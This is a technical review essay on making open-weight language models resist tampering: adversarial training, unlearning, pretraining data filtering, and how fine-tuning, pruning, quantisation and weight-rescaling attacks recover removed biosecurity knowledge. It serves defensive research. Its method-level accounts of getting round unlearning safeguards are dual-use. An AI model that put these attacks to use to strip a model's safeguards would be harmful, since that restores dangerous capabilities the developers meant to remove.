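A company could run such tests before publishing a model's weights. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, apparently in 2025, the technical reports for most of the leading open-weight models did not mention tampering tests. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Che and colleagues make the same complaint about Meta, whose published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not describe any tampering attacks.

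Casper and colleagues attribute some of this to the lack of a standard procedure. Existing toolkits cover only some kinds of tampering, and nobody yet knows which settings a tester must try and which are redundant. They also worry about incentives, because if evaluators test only how a model behaves as released, a developer can satisfy them with a superficial safeguard that a few minutes of fine-tuning would remove.

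## Would training on many kinds of tampering generalise?

Casper and colleagues give no argument for their suggestion that training against more diverse tampering might produce resistance that generalises. Spelled out, it depends on four premises:

1. Training against a narrow class of tampering leaves a model open to other kinds.
2. Different kinds of tampering exploit the same weaknesses, so training against some of them also protects against others.
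3. One model can resist all of them and stay useful.
4. Developers can afford the training, and it is stable.

If the second premise alone were false, a defender could still train the model against every attack on a list, but the model would have no protection against any others.

### Narrow attacks or weak ones?

The first premise has the best support. TAR trained against six fine-tuning set-ups but failed against LoRA, and latent adversarial training did little against longer fine-tuning. Researchers still build defences for one kind of tampering at a time. For example, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) aims to make unlearning survive quantisation by adding noise to the weights most sensitive to forgetting and updating only a few layers.

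A narrow defence can even be worse than none. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tested several methods for protecting refusals by fine-tuning every weight of the defended models on harmful examples. One method, Vaccine, trains against changes to activations. The Vaccine model complied with harmful requests more often than a baseline trained without any simulated attack in eight of the nine combinations of attack dataset and benchmark, and equally often in the ninth.

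The paper puts such failures down to weak simulated attacks, with too few steps. Its own method, PATCHER, runs one long fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model and stores the total change $\delta$ that the attack made to the weights. The defender then takes a number of training steps to reduce

$$\alpha\,L(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the loss on safe answers and $\alpha$ sets how much the attacked model counts, before simulating a new attack.

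PATCHER simulates only fine-tuning, and it did better than every other method in the comparison. According to the paper's abstract, it reduced attack success on three benchmarks by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% compared with the second-best method. All three figures come from attacks that used the BeaverTails dataset. For attacks that used Toxic-DPO instead, the same calculation gives reductions of 6%, 38% and 16%.

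Making one kind of attack stronger helped a good deal, but how much depended on the attacker's choice of text. Both explanations look partly right, at least for refusals. Showing that diversity helps would require comparing training on diverse attacks with using the same compute to train on longer attacks of a single kind.

### What correlated attacks can tell us

The main evidence that different attacks exploit shared weaknesses comes from Che and colleagues, who measured how far each of 11 attacks raised the WMDP-Bio accuracy of each of 65 models. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the models' results differed most. Three directions accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three directions would have accounted for only about 27%. They take this to suggest that different attacks exploit models through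 related mechanisms.

The attacks were probably far from equally variable, though. Che and colleagues describe centring the gains but not rescaling them, so attacks with large gains count for more. Suppose that the gains from three attacks had a standard deviation of 15 points, those from the other eight had one of 3 points, and all 11 were completely unrelated. Three directions would still account for

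$$\frac{3\times15^2}{3\times15^2+8\times3^2}\approx90\%$$

of the variation. The 89% on its own is therefore weak evidence of anything shared.

The prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks generally had weaker correlations, both with one another and with the prompt attacks, which Che and colleagues interpret as a sign of different mechanisms. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text behaved much like the gradient-free prompt attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning, which used biology papers, differed from all the other attacks along the first component. Its LoRA and full fine-tuning versions were not very similar to each other either.

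This is a problem for the second premise. Adversarial fine-tuning is the most effective attack and one of the most compute-intensive to simulate, so it is the attack a defender would most like to protect against by training on others that need less compute.

Even a very high correlation wouldn't show that training carries over from one attack to another. Pupils who do well in French tend to do well in history, but extra French lessons don't raise anyone's history marks. Write the success of attack $j$ on a model $\theta$ as

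$$s_j(\theta)=m(\theta)+u_j(\theta)$$

where $m$ is a weakness that every attack exploits and $u_j$ is a weakness that only attack $j$ exploits. If $m$ has a variance of 9 across a group of models, each $u_j$ has a variance of 1, and all of them vary independently, then any two attacks have a correlation of $9/(9+1)=0.9$. Now train one model until attack 1 gains 10 points less. The training may have lowered $m$ by 10, which would protect the model against every attack. Or it may have lowered $u_1$ by 10, in which case attack 2 works exactly as well as before. The correlation is 0.9 either way.

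Another reason Che and colleagues' models differed in $m$ is that they ranged from weakly to strongly unlearned, and a model that has lost little knowledge has little to regain under any attack. Che and colleagues weighted the models by their unlearning scores, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The weighting also nearly excluded TAR, which scored close to zero, so the analysis mostly describes models that had never trained against simulated fine-tuning, all of them from a single base model.

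Fan and colleagues benchmarked twelve unlearning methods and found that those that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to resist relearning better. They think this is because both attacks use material related to the forget set. Resistance to relearning on that material could differ markedly from resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

Testing the second premise means training against one attack and measuring the effect on another. A few published studies have done this more or less incidentally. Adding a mixed attack to TAR's training helped against other fine-tuning attacks but did not fully protect against LoRA. SAM, which trains against small weight changes, also made optimised prompts less effective, but Vaccine made fine-tuning attacks easier. Protection seems to carry over between similar attacks and only sometimes between dissimilar ones.

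Training on the weaker kinds of tampering may also add no protection. *RepSelect* (2026) tested several unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B against quantisation, fine-tuning on harmless text and an attack adapted to its own defence. For every method, ordinary fine-tuning on relevant text was at least as effective as any of these attacks. If this always held, a defender who cared only about the worst attack could ignore the others. But the ranking applies to current models, and fine-tuning easily breaks most of them. If a model withstood fine-tuning, a different attack would be the worst.

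### Average or worst case

A defender who simulates several attackers has to decide how to combine their results. Take two unlearned models and two attacks, with invented recovery fractions:

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 5% | 70% | 37.5% | 70% |

Someone who holds the weights can try both attacks and keep the better result, which is 70% with model C and 40% with model B. B is therefore safer against such a person, and a defender who minimises the worst case will choose it. A defender who minimises the average will choose C, which makes more sense if the tampering is accidental.

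TAR minimises the average loss across its training attacks, and its biology model resembled C. Most test attacks recovered almost none of the unlearned knowledge, but the most effective one recovered almost all of it.

Minimising the worst case has a drawback in training. Only the most successful attack contributes to each update, so the defender may fix one weakness, reopen another and swing back and forth. A compromise is to minimise

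$$\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\beta R_i}\Big)$$

where $R_i$ is the recovery fraction under attack $i$ and $n$ is the number of attacks. This is close to the average when $\beta$ is small and close to the worst case when $\beta$ is large. With $\beta=10$, model B scores 0.40 and model C scores 0.63, so the defender would choose B, but every attack still has some influence on the training.

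### Image classifiers trained against several attacks

Nobody knows whether one unlearned model can resist every kind of tampering, but researchers have studied a similar question in image recognition. There, an attacker makes a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker may change every pixel by a small amount. An $\ell_1$ attacker has a limit on the sum of all the changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot. An $\ell_2$ attacker has a limit on the length of the change as a vector, which falls between the other two limits.

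Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no classifier can resist certain combinations of these attackers in a simple artificial task. In an example of this task, a classifier has to guess a label, $+1$ or $-1$, from one strong clue, which usually equals the label, and 10,000 weak clues, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The weak clues add up to $+300$ or $-300$, give or take 100, so their sum is also a good guide to the label.

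- An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 moves the sum by 600 and reverses it, but hardly affects the strong clue.
- An $\ell_1$ attacker whose changes may total 2 can flip the strong clue, but hardly affects the sum.

Whichever clue the classifier relies on, one of the attackers defeats it. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, averaged over the two attackers, no classifier does better than one that always gives the same answer.

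The conflict was milder with real pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best classifier trained against both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes was right 61.1% of the time when the attacker could use whichever type worked. Classifiers trained against only one type scored 71.0% and 66.2% against that type, so 66.2% was the most to expect from a classifier trained against both. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker could use either $\ell_\infty$ changes or small rotations and shifts. The best classifier trained against both scored 83.8%, compared with a best possible 91.4%. Classifiers trained against only one type scored 0.2% or less under the same attack.

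Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker combine two types of attack in one picture, each at reduced strength. Accuracy on the digits then fell from 83.8% to 62.6%, so a model that resisted each attack separately resisted the combination less well.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compared three ways of training against all three types. The average strategy trains on the altered pictures from every attack. The worst-case strategy trains only on the most damaging alteration of each picture. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack that uses the most damaging type of change at every step of the search. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column covers blur, noise, compression and other corruptions that no classifier had trained against.

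| Trained against | Clean pictures | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Any of the three | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 75.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 | 82.7 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| All three, worst case | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 70.8 |
| All three, average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 | 76.8 |
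| All three, MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 74.2 |

Mixed training helped here. MSD was nearly as good against $\ell_\infty$ changes as training against them alone, and it did better than the single-type classifiers against the other two types. Training to minimise the worst case did not always give the best worst-case result. The average strategy beat the worst-case strategy by 5.7 points against the union of attacks, but on the digits the worst-case strategy won by 42.1% to 34.9%. MSD did best on both datasets, with 58.4% on the digits. A later paper, *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), tries to extend training against $\ell_\infty$ changes to the other types.

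The classifier in the $\ell_1$ row scored 69.1% against the attack it had trained on, which follows gradients, but only 7.9% against the full set of $\ell_1$ attacks. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model becomes hard to attack by following gradients but remains just as vulnerable to an attacker who searches in another way. Training on a mix of attacks doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier against all three types, and it looked robust until they tried attacks that don't use gradients, which cut its accuracy to 52%.

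In one of Maini and colleagues' side experiments, training a classifier against three types of change instead of one made almost no difference to how much accuracy it lost on corruptions it hadn't been trained on. The classifier trained only against $\ell_2$ changes lost 7.5 points, compared with 7.8 for the average strategy and 6.9 for MSD, which both trained on all three types. The $\ell_2$ classifier was still the most accurate on corrupted pictures, largely because it was also the most accurate on clean ones.

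In the other experiment, Maini and colleagues left $\ell_2$ changes out of MSD's training on the digits. Accuracy against a gradient-based $\ell_2$ attack fell by only 2 points, but this is weak evidence of generalisation to a held-out attack because the training already covered most of that attack. Take an $\ell_2$ change of the maximum length, 2, spread equally over $n$ pixels. Each pixel changes by $2/\sqrt n$, and the changes add up to $2\sqrt n$. The $\ell_1$ limit of 10 allows this for any $n$ up to 25, and the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 allows it for any $n$ from 45. Only changes spread over 26 to 44 pixels were new to the classifier, and they are close to ones it had trained on. Maini and colleagues see no principled reason why a defence should generalise beyond the attacks in its training.

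### What carries over to unlearning

Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility proof does not apply to unlearning. Their classifier has to give the right answer under attack, so it must rely on some feature of the input, and each feature can be corrupted by some attack. An unlearned model only has to lack knowledge of the forget set. If a model had never learned that material, an attacker could not recover it by steering, pruning, quantisation or fine-tuning on unrelated text, and the model could still do everything else well. A single model that resists all of these attacks is therefore possible in principle, but this does not show that further training can turn an existing model into one.

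Conflicts are more likely between methods that merely hide the knowledge. Unlearning methods keep weight changes small to preserve general ability, so 4-bit rounding erases them. Vaccine's poor results suggest that resisting one kind of tampering can make another easier.

The problem of combined attacks does carry over. In *Deep Ignorance*, no model withstood fine-tuning combined with prompts containing retrieved text on the subject. That attack supplies knowledge as well as recovering it, but an attacker could just as easily quantise a model after fine-tuning it, or steer it after pruning.

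Unlearning probably also has a counterpart to gradient masking, in which attacks get stuck at the start while the knowledge remains recoverable. This may explain part of TAR's resistance. Training against a mixture of attacks that all follow gradients in the usual way could give a model more ways to block them without losing the knowledge. Memorisation is another risk. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that their mixed CIFAR-10 classifiers, which reached 100% accuracy on their training images, memorised those images because the classifiers couldn't find features that held up against both attacks.

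The defender also has to balance the different kinds of attack during training. Maini and colleagues had to adjust the simulated attackers by hand to get decent results from the simpler strategies. They raised the $\ell_1$ limit from 10 to 12 for the average strategy on the digits, and on CIFAR-10 they lowered the $\ell_2$ limit from 0.5 to 0.3 for both. Their limits all applied to changes in pixels, whereas a defender against tampering has to weigh 64 steps of fine-tuning against pruning 1% of the weights or rounding to 4 bits, with no common unit for comparing the sizes of these attacks.

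### Cost and stability

Sheshadri and colleagues mention in a footnote that they combined LAT with R2D2, which searches for adversarial text, and that training became unstable. They give no figures and leave the combination to later work. Another mixture, in which one attacker perturbed the embeddings and others perturbed the activations at four layers, gave the best average resistance to jailbreaks in their comparison. It needed no more passes through the model than the embedding attacker alone, probably because one backward pass supplies the gradients for every layer.

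One unexplained failure and one success aren't enough to establish which mixtures are stable. The image experiments suggest that stability depends on how the defender combines the attackers. On the digits, the worst-case strategy exceeded 40% accuracy in only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of its runs.

Tramèr and Boneh found that the cost of their strategies grows in proportion to the number of attack types. For tampering, some types are much cheaper than others. TAR needs about 80 gradient calculations for every outer step, including its 64 attacker steps. Suppose a defender adds three more attackers:

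- An activation attacker who takes six steps adds 6.
- Che and colleagues' pruning attack used 224 forward passes, equivalent to about 75 gradient calculations if each takes three times as long as a forward pass. By reusing the result for 50 outer steps, the defender adds only 1.5 per step.
- Quantisation needs no search.

The defender also needs one extra gradient for each new attacker, which brings the total to about 90, an increase of 13%.

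Varying the fine-tuning attacks takes far more compute. Two kinds of update (full and LoRA), three learning rates and four kinds of text make 24 set-ups, and running each for 64 steps takes 1,536 attacker steps per outer step. A defender who minimises the average loss can pick one set-up at random for each outer step and run only 64 attacker steps, but one who minimises the worst case has to run all 24 to find it. TAR lacked this variety, and adding pruning and quantisation may do nothing to make up for it.

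PATCHER's method of reusing simulated attacks would reduce the computation here. If the defender simulates a 500-step attack and reuses the resulting weight change for 100 updates, the simulation averages five attack steps per update. The stored change goes out of date as the model trains, but according to the paper's analysis, this adds little error as long as the learning rate is small and the defender doesn't reuse the change for too long.

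### A mixed training loop

PATCHER's approach also makes it easier to combine attackers, because fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation all amount to adding some vector $\delta$ to the weights. A training loop might start with an unlearned model $\theta$ and work like this:

1. Every 50 updates, copy the model and fine-tune the copy. Draw the settings at random, including the text, the learning rate, the number of steps and whether to use LoRA. Store the change in the weights, and keep the last few changes from earlier attacks.
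2. Every 50 updates, work out which small share of the weights matters least for forget-set text, and store the change that sets them to zero.
3. At every update, round the weights to 4 bits and take the difference $Q(\theta)-\theta$, where $Q$ stands for rounding.
4. At every update, pick a layer at random and search for a few steps for the change in its activations that best restores forget-set text.
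5. Now and then, combine two of these attacks.
6. Measure the knowledge $K_i$ that the model shows under each attack $i$, using forget-set text that the attackers have not trained on. Then update the original weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\nabla K_i+\lambda\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big],\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\beta K_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta K_j}}$$

This is gradient descent on the compromise between the average and worst case, with $K_i$ in place of $R_i$. The attack that restores the most knowledge gets the largest weight. Results from TAR suggest basing $K_i$ on entropy instead of an unbounded loss.

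Step 2 prunes the weights that matter least for the forgotten subject, which an ordinary user might do by accident when compressing the model. A deliberate attacker would instead look for the weights that suppress the knowledge and prune those, so the training loop should include both kinds of pruning.

When a model is quantised, a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the exact gradient is zero and can't guide the defender's training. Treating the rounding error $Q(\theta)-\theta$ as a constant, as TAR does with the changes from fine-tuning, gives the defender a usable gradient. With pruning, the zero gradient is correct because a weight that the attacker sets to zero has no effect on the attacked model, whatever its original value. The defender should therefore leave that weight out of that part of the update.

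### The experiment that would settle it

A limited search found no published test of such a mixture on an unlearned model. The closest work is Yan and colleagues' PRISM, which trains against changes to both weights and activations but does not simulate pruning or quantisation. Casper and colleagues write that nobody had yet studied attacks such as pruning, merging and quantisation adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. Lang and colleagues (in 2025) and later *RepSelect* have since tested robust unlearning against quantisation, which is different from training against a mixture.

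The decisive test would hold out whole families of attack. With activation changes, fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation as the four families, it needs ten training recipes: plain unlearning, each family alone, each set of three, and all four. Every adversarial recipe gets the same total compute, so a model that trains against one family faces longer or more frequent attacks. For each family $f$, the quantity of interest is

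$$G_f=R_f(\text{best other family alone})-R_f(\text{the other three together})$$

where $R_f$ is the recovery fraction after the strongest attack from family $f$. Neither model in this comparison has trained against $f$. If $G_f$ is positive, diversity has protected the model against a kind of tampering it had never met, and has done so better than extra training against one kind.

The models must also be equally useful before the attack. *RepSelect* has a convenient rule for this, which is to take the last checkpoint whose predictions on Wikipedia text are within a set distance of the original model's. The comparison should also include tests that require writing. TamperBench, from Hossain and colleagues, would be a good starting point for the attacks, although pruning and quantisation would have to be added. An outside group could add a kind of tampering it had kept secret, such as merging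 or a combined attack.

These experiments would not be very expensive. Three runs of each recipe make 30 models, 27 of which need adversarial training. At TAR's 48,000 attacker steps per model, those 27 would take about 1.3 million steps. An earlier estimate was about two dollars per 500 steps with batches of 8 texts, which puts the whole set at about $5,000, or about $40,000 with TAR's batches of 64. The defender's own updates and failed runs would add to this.

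Three runs per recipe may be too few. If each accuracy has a random error of 2 points, the standard error of $G_f$ in biology is about 0.05, and the experiment could detect a benefit of about 0.1. But training runs can vary much more. In Sheshadri and colleagues' relearning tests, the standard error over three runs of RMU with LAT was 7.4 points, which would make a benefit of that size undetectable.

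Fine-tuning is the most important family to hold out, because no other attack is as effective. If variety helped only against pruning and quantisation, it would protect people who compress a model innocently but do little to stop an attacker. A smaller experiment could come first, in which TAR is trained against several kinds of full fine-tuning and tested with LoRA. If variety doesn't help against another form of fine-tuning, it is unlikely to help against a different family of attack.

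## Removing knowledge or only making it harder to reach

Training against a mixture of attacks can work only if further training can give a finished model weights from which the knowledge is slow to recover. Casper and colleagues suspect that this is impossible for some kinds of knowledge. Other researchers have studied what makes recovery fast or slow, and some now favour defences applied while the model is still learning, or ones that partly rebuild it afterwards.

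### Why forgotten knowledge returns

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, compared unlearned image classifiers with a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures. Both kinds of model classified about 50% of those pictures correctly, so by that measure the unlearning looked perfect. They then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% for the retrained model but rose to nearly 100% for the unlearned models, across a wide variety of unlearning methods.

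Two properties of the weights predicted how well a model would resist. One is the distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$. The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the loss along the straight line

$$\theta(s)=(1-s)\,\theta_0+s\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

If the loss stays low all the way between the two models, they lie in the same low-loss region and fine-tuning can move back through it. Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding to build a new class of unlearning methods that regularise the weights as well as the model's behaviour. They report the best resistance to relearning so far in their setting, though forgetting particular pictures is a much narrower task than forgetting a science. Their result fits what Lang and colleagues saw in language models, where the optimiser that produced the most resistance to relearning also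 seemed to end up in a different region of weight space.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that unlearning adds a single inhibitor to the network, which suppresses the whole forget set whenever the subject comes up. Fine-tuning on any part of the forget set would remove the inhibitor and bring back the rest. This would explain why Deeb and Roger's attack recovered facts it had never trained on.

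Layered unlearning tries to create several inhibitors. It splits the forget set into A, B and C. The first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, the next unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the last unlearns all three. If an attacker then retrains the model on B, this should remove the inhibitors that cover B but leave intact the one that acts only on A.

In a toy classifier of points on a plane, with only A and B to forget, layered unlearning gave protection in only one direction. Relearning B raised accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but to 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A raised accuracy on B to 96% after layered unlearning, slightly more than the 93% after ordinary unlearning. A one-layer language model with three tokens gained some protection in both directions. On Zephyr-7B, a layered version of RMU again gave one-way protection, so an attacker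 with text from the first part recovered more than one with text from the last. Switching from multiple-choice questions to raw documents made the attack stronger, raising the layered model's accuracy by about 10% on average when the attacker had later parts and the test used earlier ones.

A defender can choose the order of the layers but not which texts an attacker trains on. In the Zephyr experiments the parts were random samples of the same subject, so an attacker who collected papers from across the field would probably cover nearly every part, including the first. The results therefore support the inhibitor hypothesis better than they support layering as a defence. If the hypothesis is right, developers could try adversarial training that simulates relearning on a different random part of the forget set each time and measures how much knowledge of the rest returns.

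### Changes that fine-tuning reverses slowly

Another explanation concerns the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on forget-set text, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were much more resistant to relearning.

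Their theory, which treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, gives the share of the change along component $k$ that an attack reverses after $T$ steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that ten steps reverse 90% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps reverse about 2%, and reaching 90% takes a thousand steps.

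Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts on the minor ones. CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang, does something similar to the gradients. The table shows results for both methods when added to MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes the outputs of some of the network's blocks to be at right angles to their original values. The attacker fine-tuned on 80% of the WMDP-Cyber forget set, and the test used the other 20%. The recovery fractions are calculated from the accuracies, which are in per cent.

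| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber before attack | WMDP-Cyber after attack | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | – |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 0.94 |
| With MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 0.82 |
| With CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 0.45 |
| With CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 0.18 |

MCU does little alone, and most of the improvement comes from CIR. Together they match TAR's average recovery fraction in biology (0.17) while losing less than half a point of MMLU accuracy, although the attacks and subjects differ. These results come from the methods' own designers, and TAR's results looked better before outsiders tested it.

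Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited training could not reliably rebuild the minor components, because the attacker's gradients along them largely cancel out over a batch. They therefore consider the formula too pessimistic, since it suggests that an attacker could succeed by training for long enough. They assume that the attacker uses ordinary fine-tuning, on text that varies along the same dominant components as the forget set. An attacker who knew about the defence could subtract those components from their training signal, and an adversarial training loop could simulate this attack.

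### No information left, and one step to recover

Deeb and Roger define an answer as removed when the unlearned weights have zero mutual information with it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even if a method did remove everything in this sense, recovery need not be slow.

Their example has one weight, $a$. The input $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the correct answer is $Y=X$, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a=0$, so it always outputs 0 and reveals nothing about $Y$. An attacker who fine-tunes on correct answers minimises

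$$\tfrac12(aX-X)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

because $X^2=1$. The gradient at $a=0$ is $-1$, and one step of size 1 gives $a=1$. The model is now perfect. Recovery is this fast because the input already contains what the task needs, and the model only has to pass it on. A language model that has learned ordinary biology may be in a similar position with respect to the hazardous kind.

A second example shows that two models can perform equally badly but learn at different speeds. Let the output be $abX$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights. The model always outputs 0 at both $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. From $(0,1)$, one gradient step of size 1 again reaches a perfect model. At $(0,0)$, the gradient is zero for both weights, so gradient descent never changes them. But if the attacker first nudges both weights to 0.01, the weights roughly double at each step, and after seven steps $ab$ is about 0.96.

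Real language models offer the attacker a similar choice of starting points. In each attention head, the model compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k$ by taking their dot product. Multiplying the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ changes nothing, since

$$(\alpha q)\cdot\Big(\frac{k}{\alpha}\Big)=q\cdot k$$

The rescaled model gives the same outputs and contains the same information, but gradient descent acts on it as if the step size were $\alpha^2$ times smaller for the query weights and $\alpha^2$ times larger for the key weights. With $\alpha=8$, each changes by a factor of 64. When Rosati and colleagues made a small BERT model unlearn a task and then rescaled it, relearning took 25 steps instead of 280, though they ran this comparison only once.

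Let $\tau(\theta)$ be the number of steps an attack needs from the weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_\alpha$ be the rescaled version. A guaranteed minimum $B$ that depends only on information has to be the same for every $\alpha$, so

$$B\le\min_{\alpha}\tau(\theta_\alpha)$$

and the one-weight example shows that when the information is zero, no $B$ above one step can hold for all models. Rescaling also shows why distance in weight space isn't enough by itself. It can move the weights a long way from the original, and an attacker can move them back in a single pass.

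A guarantee would have to limit the attacker's progress. If the loss must fall by 5 for the knowledge to return, and no step can lower it by more than 0.01, the attack takes at least 500 steps. The limit must hold at every point the attacker might pass through, for every permitted step size and optimiser, and from every rescaled starting point. Rosati and colleagues describe these requirements but have no bound that meets them. They also say that unlearning and filtering can still be useful, since either may slow an attack in practice.

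This result gives some support to the aim of adversarial training, which is to change what happens during an attack rather than what the released model contains. Rescaling is also a kind of tampering that TAR never simulated. It takes one pass over the query and key weights, so adding it to a training mixture would require little compute.

### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the relevant documents before training. *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. A filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from biosecurity papers. The strong version of the filter removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of the main training set. In the last phase of training, the weak version kept some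 flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

The attackers then fine-tuned the models on papers about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, updating either all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with post-training defences. The exception was an attack on activations, which raised multiple-choice scores but failed when the model had to judge complete answers without seeing the options. The filtered models lost no measurable ability outside biology.

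That factor of ten comes from comparing filtering with only two post-training defences, circuit breaking with and without LAT. The researchers left out TAR, citing its cost, delicacy and poor results in outside tests, so they didn't compare filtering with any method that simulates fine-tuning.

In a University of Oxford news item about the work, Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Later results cast doubt on this claim as stated. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the published models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps of plain gradient descent. The table gives percentage accuracy on the attacker's training questions and on held-out questions, averaged over three runs.

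| Model | Rescaling | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Strong filter | None | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Strong filter | $\alpha=8$ | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered | $\alpha=1/24$ | 61.5 | 42.7 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model to slow its learning made it look more resistant than the filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous documents. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights are scaled.

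Their figures support a weaker conclusion. On held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind, though the gap could be noise because the standard deviations over three runs were 5.0 and 2.2 points. An attacker would also rescale the unfiltered model if that helped, so a fair comparison would use the best $\alpha$ for each. Training for 293 steps on exam questions is also a very different attack from training for 10,000 steps on papers. The experiment does show that a good part of the measured gap depended on a setting that an attacker can change with almost no effort.

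According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data works best for whole fields of science and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear how well it would work where dangerous and useful skills overlap, as attack and defence do in computer security. One attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective. To use filtering, a developer who already has a finished model would have to train another.

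Adversarial training would be easier on a model trained on filtered data, because it would only need to slow the model's learning of the subject, not remove knowledge of it. Slowing such learning was the original purpose of Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models.

### Suppressing it while the model learns

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a model could be made slower to learn a subject than one that had never been trained on it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed the documents most closely related to it from the training set, up to 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Each ascent step makes the model assign slightly lower probability to medical text, and the ordinary training in between repairs any damage to other subjects.

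Resistance was measured by how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. The attacker used the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest against each model. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters. Losses are relative to the model trained on everything, and a higher loss means worse predictions.

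| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | PubMed tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER needed more than 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest models. General ability fell slightly. Ability in biology fell more, but less than under RMU.

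How thoroughly a model has lost a subject is a poor guide to how long it will take to relearn it. The RMU row shows that RMU hid medical knowledge at least as well as DETER before the attack but hardly slowed the attacker. Glarou and Jaggi also ran a side experiment on small models. The optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and they compared keeping separate averages for suppression with sharing one set. In one case, sharing raised the loss on medical text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate averages, yet the attacker needed about as many tokens either way.

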